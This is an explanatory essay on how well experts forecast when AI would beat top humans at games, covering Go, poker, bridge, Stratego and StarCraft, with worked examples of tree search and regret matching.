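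Hsu's date was nearly perfect, but AlphaGo did not work the way he expected. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which he had said "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans. He also had a gut feeling that a cheaper machine that university students could build would be enough, but a large company backed AlphaGo. Because he was wrong about the method, his accurate date is weaker evidence of foresight than the ratio of 1.00 suggests.

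Coulom and others developed Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. A program using this method starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. From there it plays quick, partly random moves to the end of the game, because a finished game is easy to score. It then credits the win or loss to each move that led to that position and starts again. After many thousands of these playouts, it chooses the move it has tried most often.

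The program must divide its playouts between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. In the common version called UCT, it picks the move with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of playouts through that move, *w* the number of those it won, *N* the total from the position, and *c* a constant that sets how much it explores. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that, of 1,000 playouts, move A has won 330 out of 600 and move B 50 out of 100. A has the better win rate, 0.55 against 0.50, but the second term is 0.11 for A and 0.26 for B. B's total is higher, so the program tries B next.

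This method avoided both of Hsu's problems, because it spends little time on bad moves and needs no formula for judging an unfinished position. It also let Go programs benefit more from faster computers. Extra processing power had done little for them between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that doubling the computing power of a program using the new method added around 100 rating points, enough to beat the same program on the old hardware about 65% of the time, though each further doubling added less.

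In July 2014, the magazine that had printed Hsu's case for brute force published *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), an article on how randomness might finally let AI master Go.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery met in San Francisco to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel, someone asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, who had helped create the chess machine Belle, answered first. He recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 at which everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a program would beat the world champion.

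The questioner then asked the audience to vote, starting at 90 years and working down to 10, and hands went up along the way. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man raised his hand and the audience laughed. The man explained that he had been thinking of progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions, because he saw Go as a human problem as well as a logical one. He was right about the date, but AlphaGo did not analyze its opponents' facial expressions.

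*In Honor of Alan Turing*, in the Communications of the ACM, counted 32 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, at the event, and ACM (2012) put the audience at more than 1,000. Nobody recorded how the winners voted, and many people in the room never raised a hand. The vote therefore can't support the story as people retell it, in which 33 winners were there and none foresaw a result less than four years away.

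The question was also ambiguous, because "ninety years" could mean within ninety years or about ninety years from now. On the first reading, anyone who expected a quick result should have raised a hand at the start and kept it up, but new hands went up at fifty, to some surprise. A fair number of people chose ten years, and some of them may have meant "ten at most" and taken "less than ten" to mean very soon. It was also unclear how strong the human opponent had to be, and programs were already beating good amateurs.

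Thompson's story probably led people to vote for later dates, because he was an authority on computer games warning against optimism just before a public vote. The story may not have been accurate. If he meant the 1982 panel, the Spracklens' forecast was exactly right and his own was too late. Overly optimistic chess forecasts had already led Levy to doubt Deep Blue, and by 2012 they were also making people too cautious about Go.

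The vote does show that hardly anyone there would say "less than ten years" in public. A person whose honest median forecast was ten years would have been late, with a wait ratio of 2.7 against the Lee match and 2.0 against the Ke match, but not nearly as late as Hut.

### One stone a year

Anyone in that audience could have made a better forecast from published ranks. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Computer-go.info treats each step as a third of a stone, which would make a professional 9-dan equal to an amateur 9-dan, if that amateur rank existed.

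Grace found that Zen, Crazy Stone's main rival, had gained close to one dan a year on the online server KGS. In March 2012 Zen held a rank of 5 dan there. So the calculation is

(9 − 5) stones ÷ 1 stone a year = 4 years,

which gives March 2016, the month of the Lee match.

The exact agreement is luck, but a separate result supports the starting point. The American Go E-Journal reported that in the same March, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki twice, by 11 points with five handicap stones and by 20 points with four. By the usual convention, a four-stone handicap is worth about three and a half stones, which puts Zen at around 5½ dan, slightly above its KGS rank.

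However, ranking systems differ, two games are weak evidence, and the programs ran on very different hardware. If the gap was between 2.5 and 5.5 stones, and programs improved by 0.8 to 1 stone a year, they would have closed it in 2.5 to 6.9 years, between late 2014 and early 2019. Even the longest estimate is well short of ten years.

Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, had published a projection of this kind in 2011. According to Brundage, it put the crossover in 2015. Measured against the Lee match, it was slightly too early, with a wait ratio of 0.80.

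A similar calculation was possible even when Hut spoke. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, took an eleven-stone handicap against three trainee professionals and beat two of them. That result put it at about 6 kyu, or fourteen stones below a top professional. Grace found that the best programs in an annual challenge, with prizes from Taiwan's Ing Foundation, had been improving by a bit under a stone a year. At one stone a year the gap would close in 2011, and at three quarters of a stone a year it would close in 2016. Hut's forecast of a hundred years implied an improvement of one stone every seven years.

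But the improvement was uneven. The Ing record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change for three years at another point. *AlphaGo*, in the British Go Journal, reports that the foundation offered over $1 million for a win without a handicap. When it withdrew its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for eleven stones or more. Anyone forecasting from the trend in 2001 had to assume that somebody would find a way to continue it.

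Programmers doubted the trend again ten years later. In *Provocative Question*, a March 2012 discussion on a players' forum, Ingo Althöfer wrote that several Monte Carlo programmers had until recently expected their method to hit a limit soon, and that he had believed them. Thompson had feared the same for brute force in chess in 1981. Players could also notice the trend without basing their forecasts on it. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player called the bots' progress stunning and noted that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years before, but still guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

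Coulom had better grounds for his 2014 forecast of ten years. Programs had beaten top professionals with a four-stone handicap in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but in both 2013 and 2014 one of the two leading programs had lost at that handicap. Gaining four stones in ten years would have been slow by historical standards, but faster than the programs' progress since 2012.

Bostrom's forecast of a decade is harder to explain, because he himself noted that programs were improving by about one dan a year. At that rate, they should close a gap of about four stones in about four years. He may have counted each professional rank as a full dan instead of a third of one, which would make the gap about nine dan and the forecast close to a decade, but he may have had some other reason.

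### AlphaGo

Late in 2014, programmers began to choose Go moves with deep neural networks, layered systems that learn from examples. Chess Programming Wiki describes two teams that tried this independently that year, one of which trained an eight-layer network on professional games. In May, an outsider commenting on a blog post of extracts from *The Mystery of Go* had asked whether anyone had tried deep networks with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. He didn't expect it to match the best programs.

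DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two such networks with Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network proposes the next move, and a value network predicts who will win (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). DeepMind first trained the networks on 30 million moves from human games, until they could predict the human's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself and adjusting its networks after the games.

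The policy network focuses the search on the few moves worth trying. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, rather than relying on random games alone. Brundage notes that even without tree search, AlphaGo's networks outperformed every earlier program that used it.

In a private match in October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. Fan told Scientific American, in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that he had expected to win. The referee, Toby Manning, had also expected Fan to win, and said players thought professional level was "another 10 years or so" away.

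DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. On 22 December 2015, between the match and the announcement, Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) put its title question to Metaculus users. Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast stood at 30% before the Fan Hui news and 90% after it. The 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But the forecasters didn't know that an AI had already beaten a professional, so their error was only partly a failure to foresee technology. Their forecast was also fairly bold, since a 30% chance every year would make the event more likely than not within two years, far sooner than Coulom's ten.

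Predictions for the Lee match varied. The professional Myungwan Kim, quoted in *Go has fallen to computer domination*, said the version of AlphaGo that had played Fan would have no chance, and his colleagues thought it needed a handicap of one or two stones. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built the champion draughts program, also backed Lee but thought AlphaGo could reach the top within a year or two. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation called the match even. The two main forecasting platforms gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

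The professionals had studied the October games carefully, but DeepMind had five more months to improve the program. After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters overcorrected slightly. They gave Lee a 25% chance in Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining*, and he won the fourth game.

Fortune (2017) reported that by January 2017 an updated version had won 60 unofficial online games in a row against leading players, including Ke Jie. It won all three games of the official match in May. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) points out that winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the better player. But in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version that had learned entirely from self-play and beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace therefore accepts 2017 as a reasonable date for AI reaching top human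 level.

### Why the forecasts were late

Levy blamed his error on the decision by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to take on Go, which Levy could hardly have predicted. Money and people certainly mattered. Individuals, pairs and small university groups had written the earlier programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo used 1,202 against Fan Hui, along with 176 graphics processors.

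In DeepMind's own tests, changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200, an amateur level, to well above 3000, a professional one. On the smallest machine it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Brundage reports that game AI experts at a gathering about a year before the Fan Hui news generally thought a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress.

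But the sudden investment probably accounts for only a few years of the error. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, and a Facebook program by one or two researchers had gained two or three dan in a few months. At the old rate, programs would have gained the roughly two stones that remained after 7 dan by 2018. Those stones might have been harder to gain than the earlier ones, so 2020 would not have been surprising, but that is still earlier than 2024.

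The need for new methods excuses Hut's forecast more than any made in 2014. In 1997 neither Monte Carlo tree search nor a practical deep network for Go existed, and without them progress might have stopped. By the time Coulom spoke, his own method had been raising Go programs' ranks for eight years. The trend had twice continued because somebody found a new idea, so in Armstrong and Sotala's terms it depended on insight as much as grind. Two cases are too few to show that new ideas come at predictable times, but they suggest that "nobody knows how to do it yet" was a poor reason for adding decades to a forecast.

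Levy also based his 2035 forecast on a common argument. Strong Go players often say that one side has "better shape", but they can't explain what good shape is or how much it is worth. He asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from the experts. The New York Times writer who had quoted Hut similarly argued in 1997 that a decent Go program would need the intuitive knowledge that is a hallmark of human intelligence.

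Levy was right that players couldn't explain shape, but he wrongly assumed that programmers needed an explanation. Monte Carlo programs reached 5 dan largely by counting wins, and AlphaGo's networks learned shape from records of good players' games. AlphaGo needed millions of examples where a person needs few, and later surveys of AI researchers included a separate forecasting question about this difference. But Go had plenty of examples, because players had been recording their games for centuries and a program could generate more by playing itself.

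The argument also lacked a rate of progress, so although it showed why Go was hard, it could not be used to estimate whether the problem would take ten years or forty. Levy had based his rate for chess on programs' ratings. He had a similar series of handicaps and ranks for Go, but he reasoned instead from what the experts could explain.

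## Poker and bridge: forecasting games with hidden cards

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Bookmakers had given it about one chance in five or six. A leading bridge player offered £1 million in 1989 for a program that could beat him, then later withdrew the offer because programs were improving so fast. Yet in 2022 a prominent AI researcher called bridge unsolved.

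### Why looking ahead is not enough

A chess program can work out a move's value from the position on the board, but the value of a poker bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that the value of an action depends on the probability with which the player takes it.

A small game shows why. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be an ace or a queen, and Ben always has a king. Ann looks at her card, then either checks or bets one more chip. If she checks, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can call by adding a chip, or fold and lose the chip he has already put in.

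Ann should always bet with the ace, since betting never earns less than checking. The queen is harder to play. If she never bluffs with it, Ben can safely fold whenever she bets, and she wins only one chip with each ace. If she always bluffs, Ben should always call, and she loses two chips with each queen. An opponent who learns either habit can take advantage of it, so Ann has to bluff only some of the time, at random.

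Suppose she bluffs with a fraction *b* of her queens. A bet then comes from a queen with probability *b*/(1 + *b*). Ben pays one chip for the chance to win the three already in the pot, so he breaks even on calling when a quarter of her bets are bluffs:

*b*/(1 + *b*) = 1/4, which gives *b* = 1/3.

Ben, in turn, has to call often enough that bluffing gains Ann nothing. If he calls with probability *c*, a bluff earns her one chip when he folds and loses two when he calls, while checking the queen always loses one:

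(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = −1, which gives *c* = 2/3.

These two frequencies form an equilibrium, in which Ann wins an average of a third of a chip per hand. She can work out from the sizes of the bet and the pot that she should bluff with one queen in three, without studying Ben's face or character.

A program that searched ahead only from the queen couldn't find this answer, because the right number of bluffs depends on how often Ann bets with the ace. In poker, the best play with one hand depends on what the player would have done with others, whereas a chess program can ignore positions that did not arise.

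### Regret matching

Real poker has far too many decisions for anyone to write out such equations by hand. A procedure called regret matching finds the frequencies by repeated play. The table shows Ann's average winnings per hand if she always bets her aces. Ben loses whatever she wins.

| | Ben calls | Ben folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bluffs with the queen | 0 | 1 |
| Ann checks the queen | 0.5 | 0 |

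After each round, the program calculates how much more or less each option would have earned than the player's current mixture of options. It adds this difference to a running total for that option, called its regret. In the next round, it plays only the options with positive regret, in proportion to their regret, or all options with equal probability if none has positive regret.

Ann starts by bluffing half the time, and Ben starts by calling half the time. Against Ben's strategy, always bluffing would earn Ann 0.5 and always checking would earn 0.25, while her even mix earns 0.375. Bluffing therefore has a regret of 0.125 and checking has a regret of −0.125. The first four rounds go as follows, with regrets totalled at the end of each round.

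| Round | Ann bluffs | Ben calls | Regret: bluff | Regret: check | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

In round two Ann always bluffs and Ben always calls, so she would have done better to check. By round four she has stopped bluffing, which makes Ben's calls a mistake. By round seven he folds 80% of the time, which makes bluffing profitable again. In round ten she bluffs about two-thirds of the time when she holds a queen.

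The players' choices keep swinging like this, but their averages over all the rounds approach 1/3 and 2/3. Regret matching guarantees that each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so in the long run neither could have gained much by sticking to any one option. In a two-player game like this one, that makes the average strategies close to an equilibrium.

### From one decision to a whole game

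Counterfactual regret minimisation, which a group at the University of Alberta published in 2007, extends this to games with many decisions. It keeps separate regrets for every situation a player can tell apart, based on the player's own cards and the betting so far. It is called "counterfactual" because it calculates an option's value as if the player had tried to reach that situation, weighting the result only by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there.

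Going through every possible hand would be slow, so Libratus used a version that takes samples. According to Brown and Sandholm, it plays simulated hands against itself and updates one player's strategy per hand. At each of that player's decisions, it tries every action, while for the opponent it picks one action at random according to the current strategy. It then adds to each action's regret the value of that action minus the average value of the current strategy. The players then swap roles. The program starts by choosing actions completely at random and uses no hands played by humans.

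The method works only if the game is small enough to store. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points, and the Alberta group essentially solved it in 2015. The no-limit game, in which a player may bet everything at any time, has about 10¹⁶¹, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017). Brown and Sandholm, at Carnegie Mellon, had the same general approach as the Alberta group, but their game was too large to solve directly.

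### Few people put a date on poker

Poker has far fewer dated forecasts than chess. *Games solved*, a set of lecture slides by Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013), reproduces two lists of predictions by games researchers, one made in 1990 for 2000 and the other made in 2000 for 2010. Both lists include bridge but not poker. Computer scientists had mostly ignored poker until the 1990s. In 2001 the Alberta group's program Poki played at a strong intermediate level. Its designers wrote that it was still considerably weaker than the best human players, but they did not predict when it would catch up.

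A forecast with a date would also have needed to define what counted as beating the best players. Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost a limit hold'em match to professionals in 2007 and won one in 2008, so "computers will beat the best at poker" could have come true nine years before Libratus. AI researchers were asked for a date in surveys that began in 2016, but the milestone was winning the World Series of Poker. Most of the other forecasts that can be scored were about a single match and were made just before it or on its first day.

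### Claudico and the odds against Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's previous program, Claudico, played four professionals in 2015 and lost. According to Card Player, a poker magazine, the match took place in May, each professional played 20,000 hands, and together they finished 732,700 chips ahead. The big blind, a compulsory bet that serves as the usual unit for measuring results, was 100 chips. The professionals' win rate was therefore

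7,327 big blinds ÷ 80,000 hands = 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

The university's researchers did not accept that this proved the humans better, given how much luck affects poker. They arranged a longer rematch, which began on 11 January 2017 at a Pittsburgh casino. Jason Les and Dong Kim returned from the first team, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou joined them. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, a university news release, reported that betting sites were offering between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus. In probabilities,

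1/(4 + 1) = 20% and 1/(5 + 1) = 16.7%,

before removing the bookmakers' margin, which would lower both figures slightly. These forecasts earn poor Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.69.

One result can't show that the odds were unreasonable, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Doug Polk, who had played Claudico, also doubted that Libratus would win. He watched the first hands online, saw many of Claudico's strategies, and told Aupperlee (2017), in *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, that the improvement needed to beat the humans was "just not that likely". Les, however, told Spice, "I don't know what to expect," and compared Libratus to someone who had practised alone in Antarctica for years.

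Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with his student Noam Brown, believed it was stronger than Claudico. He had played it the night before the match and "got destroyed", but he is not a professional, so his loss was little evidence of how the match would go. *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017) reports that he sounded delighted when Libratus led after the first day.

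Polk's argument used the previous result sensibly, but it did not include how fast poker programs were improving. Chess and Go forecasters had ratings or ranks to plot, but poker programs mostly played one another in an annual competition, so a win there did not show how far they were behind professionals. Claudico's loss was a single data point, which was not enough to estimate a trend.

There were other signs that the program might have improved a lot. Claudico had run on one computer that Sandholm brought to the casino, while Libratus ran on about half of a supercomputer. Spice described Libratus as two generations ahead. The Alberta group had also just announced that its program DeepStack had beaten professionals at the same game, although Nautilus reports that the players at the casino thought those professionals were weaker. These signs should probably have moved the odds closer to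 even, though they weren't enough to calculate exact odds.

### How Libratus won

Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 17,662.5 big blinds, or 14.7 per 100 hands. Libratus beat each of the four individually, and one of them, McAulay, said it was tougher than he had expected.

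To reduce luck, the organisers split the professionals into pairs and dealt each hand twice, so that one member of the pair held the cards that the computer held against the other. Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance at 99.98%, which implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. If luck affected Claudico's shorter match equally, its standard error was about 5, and the humans' lead of 9.2 was a little under two standard errors. So the university had some reason to call the 2015 result inconclusive, although the humans were probably better.

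The result swung by almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands in the twenty months between the two matches. The opponents were not quite the same, but neither that nor luck is likely to explain such a large change.

Libratus had three parts. The first produced the blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, by treating similar situations as identical. A bet of $101 counted as a bet of $100, for example, and on the last betting round the program sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. This reduced the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹², few enough for counterfactual regret minimisation.

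The second part worked out a more detailed strategy during play, starting no later than the third betting round. It could not simply solve the rest of the hand as a separate game, for the same reason that Ann can't decide what to do with her queen without considering her ace. A strategy that looked better against the hands an opponent was expected to hold might do badly against other hands, and a good opponent could exploit this by changing which hands he played.

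Libratus avoided the problem by letting its imaginary opponent choose, for every hand he might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount that the blueprint estimated the hand was worth. Solving the game with this choice added produces a strategy that doesn't make any important hand more valuable to the opponent. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are wrong by no more than Δ, a perfect opponent can gain at most 2Δ more than against the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

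The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. The professionals met each evening to compare notes and look for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. The program picked the three most serious gaps those bets exposed and calculated proper responses to them. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (2017) stresses the contrast with earlier programs, which tried to learn and exploit an opponent's habits. A program that does so can become exploitable itself, so Libratus only corrected its own weaknesses.

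Libratus therefore bluffed at a superhuman level without modelling its opponents. A player quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* said that humans usually have one or two bet sizes for a situation, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15. Professionals look for an edge in their opponents' betting patterns, and this mix gave them very little to exploit.

Several people at Carnegie Mellon expected the work to have uses beyond poker. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, told Darrow that the match would "show we can program computers to be deceptive", and suggested that a phone might one day negotiate the price of a ride without revealing what its owner would pay. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be scored. The poker result was also weak evidence that computers would learn to negotiate. Unlike two poker players, a buyer and a seller can both gain from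 a deal. They also usually talk, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result for a negotiator who misunderstands what the other side wants. As with chess in 1997, people were treating a win at one game as progress on a much wider skill.

### Pluribus and six players

Researchers had focused mainly on two-player poker, partly because the equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to games with more players. Sandholm had called the two-player game "the last frontier for the foreseeable future" on the first day of the Libratus match. Two and a half years later, in July 2019, he and Brown reported in *Science* that their new program, Pluribus, had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

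Pluribus also learned a blueprint by playing against itself, using counterfactual regret minimisation without any proof that it would work for six players. Its main innovation was its search during play. Libratus had calculated to the end of the hand, which would take far too long with six players, so Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead. It assumed that each remaining player might then follow either the blueprint or one of three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising. A strategy that does well against all four is hard for opponents to exploit by changing style.

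Because of this, the blueprint took only 12,400 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour), compared with about 6 million for Libratus's.

| Program | Year | Players at the table | Hands | Result, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | 2 | 80,000 | −9.2 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 2 | 120,000 | +14.7 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 6 | 10,000 | +4.8 |

The Pluribus figure comes from games with one copy of the program and five professionals, adjusted statistically to remove some of the luck. Its standard error was 2.5, so the lead was just under two standard errors, much less decisive than Libratus's. Pluribus also won a second experiment, in which one professional at a time played against five copies of the program.

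The conditions were also more restricted than in a casino. Every player began each hand with 100 big blinds, so nobody had to manage a shrinking stack as in a tournament, and the players could not discuss their hands or team up. Pluribus did not adapt to individual opponents. It showed that self-play could work well in games with more than two players, but it didn't have to handle alliances, as a Diplomacy program must.

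### The million-pound bridge offer

Bridge adds a partner. The two pairs first bid for the right to name the trump suit, then play 13 tricks with one player's cards face up on the table. Partners use their bids as a code to describe their hands to each other, and the rules require them to explain the code to their opponents.

Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best bridge players, offered £1 million of his own money to anyone who could produce a computer that beat him. Later accounts date the offer to 1990 or 1992, but Wignail was already discussing it on 30 May 1989 in *Can computers play bridge?*, a New Zealand newspaper column. The terms also vary by source. In Wignail's column, the computer had to beat Zia. In an undated Tech Monitor report, it had to beat Zia and his partner, and in The Spectator's *Bridge* (2017), computers had to beat a team of Zia's choice.

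Challengers did not have to stake any money against Zia, although people usually call his offer a bet. The offer is therefore stronger evidence of his confidence than an even-money bet would be. If he had a 10% chance of losing, it would have cost him £100,000 on average, and he could gain only publicity. Tech Monitor reported that the best programs were barely a match for an average club player.

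Wignail reports that Derek Rimington, a bridge expert and programmer, advised Zia to be careful about the challenge. Rimington had given a computer some of the deals from a televised game that Zia had just won. On one deal, Zia had reached a contract that failed by one trick, while the computer bid to a better one. On another, the computer defeated a contract that the human defenders had failed to defeat. On a third, it could not find the winning line that the English expert Tony Forrester had played. Wignail doubted that the challenge would ever take place.

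### GIB and the withdrawal

Zia changed his mind because of GIB, a program by Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon. Ginsberg called it "the first expert-level computer bridge player" (quoted in Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). GIB dealt many possible arrangements of the unseen cards, worked out the result of each play in each arrangement, and chose the play that did best on average. It could analyse a hand in about a second and a half.

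In 1998 GIB played 14 deals against Zia and Michael Rosenberg and lost narrowly, with the result in doubt until the last deal. Zia then withdrew the offer. The Spectator's account implies that he withdrew it in about 1996, which seems unlikely because GIB did not play its first serious tournament until July 1997.

Zia's withdrawal of his offer was in effect a forecast that a program might soon win, and it was premature. The Spectator reported in 2017 that computer bridge still hadn't reached world-class level, and no program had claimed such a win by 2022, so he could have left the offer open for at least another 24 years without paying.

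GIB's method helps explain why progress slowed. The program analyzed each imagined deal as if every player could see all the cards. Suppose a player must eventually guess which opponent holds a queen. The queen's location is known in every imagined deal, so the analysis gives no extra value to a play that avoids the guess or gathers information first. It also gives no value to concealing the program's own cards. GIB still handled card play well, but bidding consists largely of giving and hiding information, and for bidding it relied on a database of several thousand rules written by people.

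Counterfactual regret minimisation doesn't solve the problem directly either, because its guarantee covers only games between two players who each remember everything they have seen. Bridge partners win and lose together, but they don't count as one such player because neither can see the other's cards.

### Bridge forecasts since 2000

The games researchers whose predictions Hsu reproduces expected that by 2010 bridge programs would reach "grand master" level, which they defined as beating most human players. Programs probably reached that level early. In 2005 the Dutch program Jack played seven strong pairs over 28 deals each, winning three matches and losing four. Six of the pairs played at the top level in the Netherlands, and against those six Jack scored 333 points to 295. The remaining pair beat it 90–26. Jack's own team organised the matches and reported that people gained a big advantage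 by using imagination in ways that confused Jack but not their partners.

Beating bridge champions is a different milestone. In February 2017, a few weeks after Libratus's win, users of a bridge site voted in the thread *BetaBridge DeepMind AI* (2017) on when AI would reach it. One voted for 2021 but added that it might take longer because bridge wasn't attractive enough to top developers. No program had done it by March 2022, five years later, so the wait ratio for that forecast is below 0.8.

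Another user said it would happen five years after IBM, Google or a company with similar resources decided to try. That forecast separates the game's difficulty from whether anyone will work on it, and it can't be proved wrong until someone starts. Several others also pointed to a lack of interest.

Two users in the thread argued that bridge would resist computers because it involves psychology and incomplete information. This was a weak argument so soon after Libratus had won at poker, which involves both. A better objection was that a program trained by self-play might invent a bidding code that no human could recognise. It would then be unable to play with an unfamiliar partner, even another program trained separately. Poker doesn't have this problem, because players have no partner who needs to understand their bets.

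### NooK in 2022

In March 2022, several news outlets ran headlines that an AI had beaten bridge champions. Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reported that NooK, from the French company NukkAI, had beaten the records of eight champions. NooK combined neural networks with logical rules, which made its choices easier to explain than those of a neural network alone.

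The event left out most of what separates bridge from other card games. As Vanian (2022) explains in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, there was no bidding, and NooK never played against the champions. NooK and the champions played similar deals against the same computer opponents, and NooK got better results. *Bridge to Explainable AI* more carefully describes the result as a win at "a core aspect of the game".

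Brown objected publicly that bidding was the hardest part and that adaptable humans are much harder to play against than a fixed program. He wrote that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I." A forecast whose resolution criteria said only "beats world champions at bridge" might have resolved yes based on the headlines, but the milestone had not been met under any criteria that required the whole game.

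### Stratego and language models

Stratego, a two-player board game, has much more hidden information than poker. Each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and a game can last hundreds of moves. In 2022 DeepMind reported in *Science* that its program DeepNash had won 84% of 50 ranked games against expert humans on an online platform and reached the top three in its rankings. DeepNash learned through self-play, using a method designed to settle near an equilibrium, and did no search during play. In late 2025 a university-led team reported a program that played well above the level of the best humans and had cost only a few thousand dollars to train. There was too little public forecasting about Stratego to judge forecasters by either result.

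General-purpose language models, unlike Libratus, are not built for poker. *PokerBench* (2025) compared models' choices with near-equilibrium play in 11,000 situations, and the best model, GPT-4, matched it only a little over half the time. In October 2025 nine newer models played one another at no-limit hold'em for five days, and OpenAI's o3 won the most. They played about 3,800 hands, roughly a thirtieth of the number in Libratus's match, so luck may have decided much of the ranking.

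Contests of this sort rank models against each other but do not show how they would do against professionals or Libratus. Their performance against those opponents may also depend on the rules about tools. A model that can write and run its own code could use counterfactual regret minimisation during the match, so the contest would partly test its programming. Anyone forecasting when a language model will beat the best poker players needs to say whether the model may run code.

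## StarCraft and other video games: a milestone nearly reached and then left

StarCraft II is a real-time science-fiction war game, usually for two players. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals at it in December 2018, sooner than several forecasters had expected. In 2019 it rose above 99.8% of ranked players, and DeepMind then largely stopped working on the game. As of December 2026, no program seems to have beaten the best human player in a fair match. The same forecast can therefore be much too late if AlphaStar's results count, or somewhat too early if a program must beat the best player.

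### What StarCraft adds

Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Unlike poker players, who cannot look at an opponent's cards, StarCraft players can send a unit to scout. Huang, Wu and colleagues emphasise this difference in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. Scouting takes time and attention, so players have to decide when the information is worth it.

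The 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, by Calderone, Keet and colleagues, introduced research tools for the game and listed its other difficulties. A player may control hundreds of units, and the benefit of an early decision may not appear until thousands of steps later. Each step allows about 10²⁶ possible actions, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), compared with about 38 legal moves in a typical chess position. The game also keeps running while a player thinks.

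No single army beats all the others. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units, and most professionals specialise in one.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2018

In 2017 MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft Pros Are Ready to Battle AI* reported how two leading players rated their chances against AI. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 world champion, then 24, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He thought programs like AlphaGo reacted badly to unexpected situations and could not yet combine short-term and long-term decisions. Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, was less sure, because machines never tire and can act much faster than people.

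Dave Churchill, who ran a yearly contest for StarCraft programs, estimated that the milestone was five to ten years away. He added that most Go experts would have given the same estimate for Go a month before AlphaGo appeared.

Around the start of 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar won its first match on 12 December 2018, although DeepMind kept it secret until 24 January. The win came 19 days before the end of the year, so as a median forecast his was almost exactly right. Brundage admitted that he had chosen the date partly because it made a more interesting prediction.

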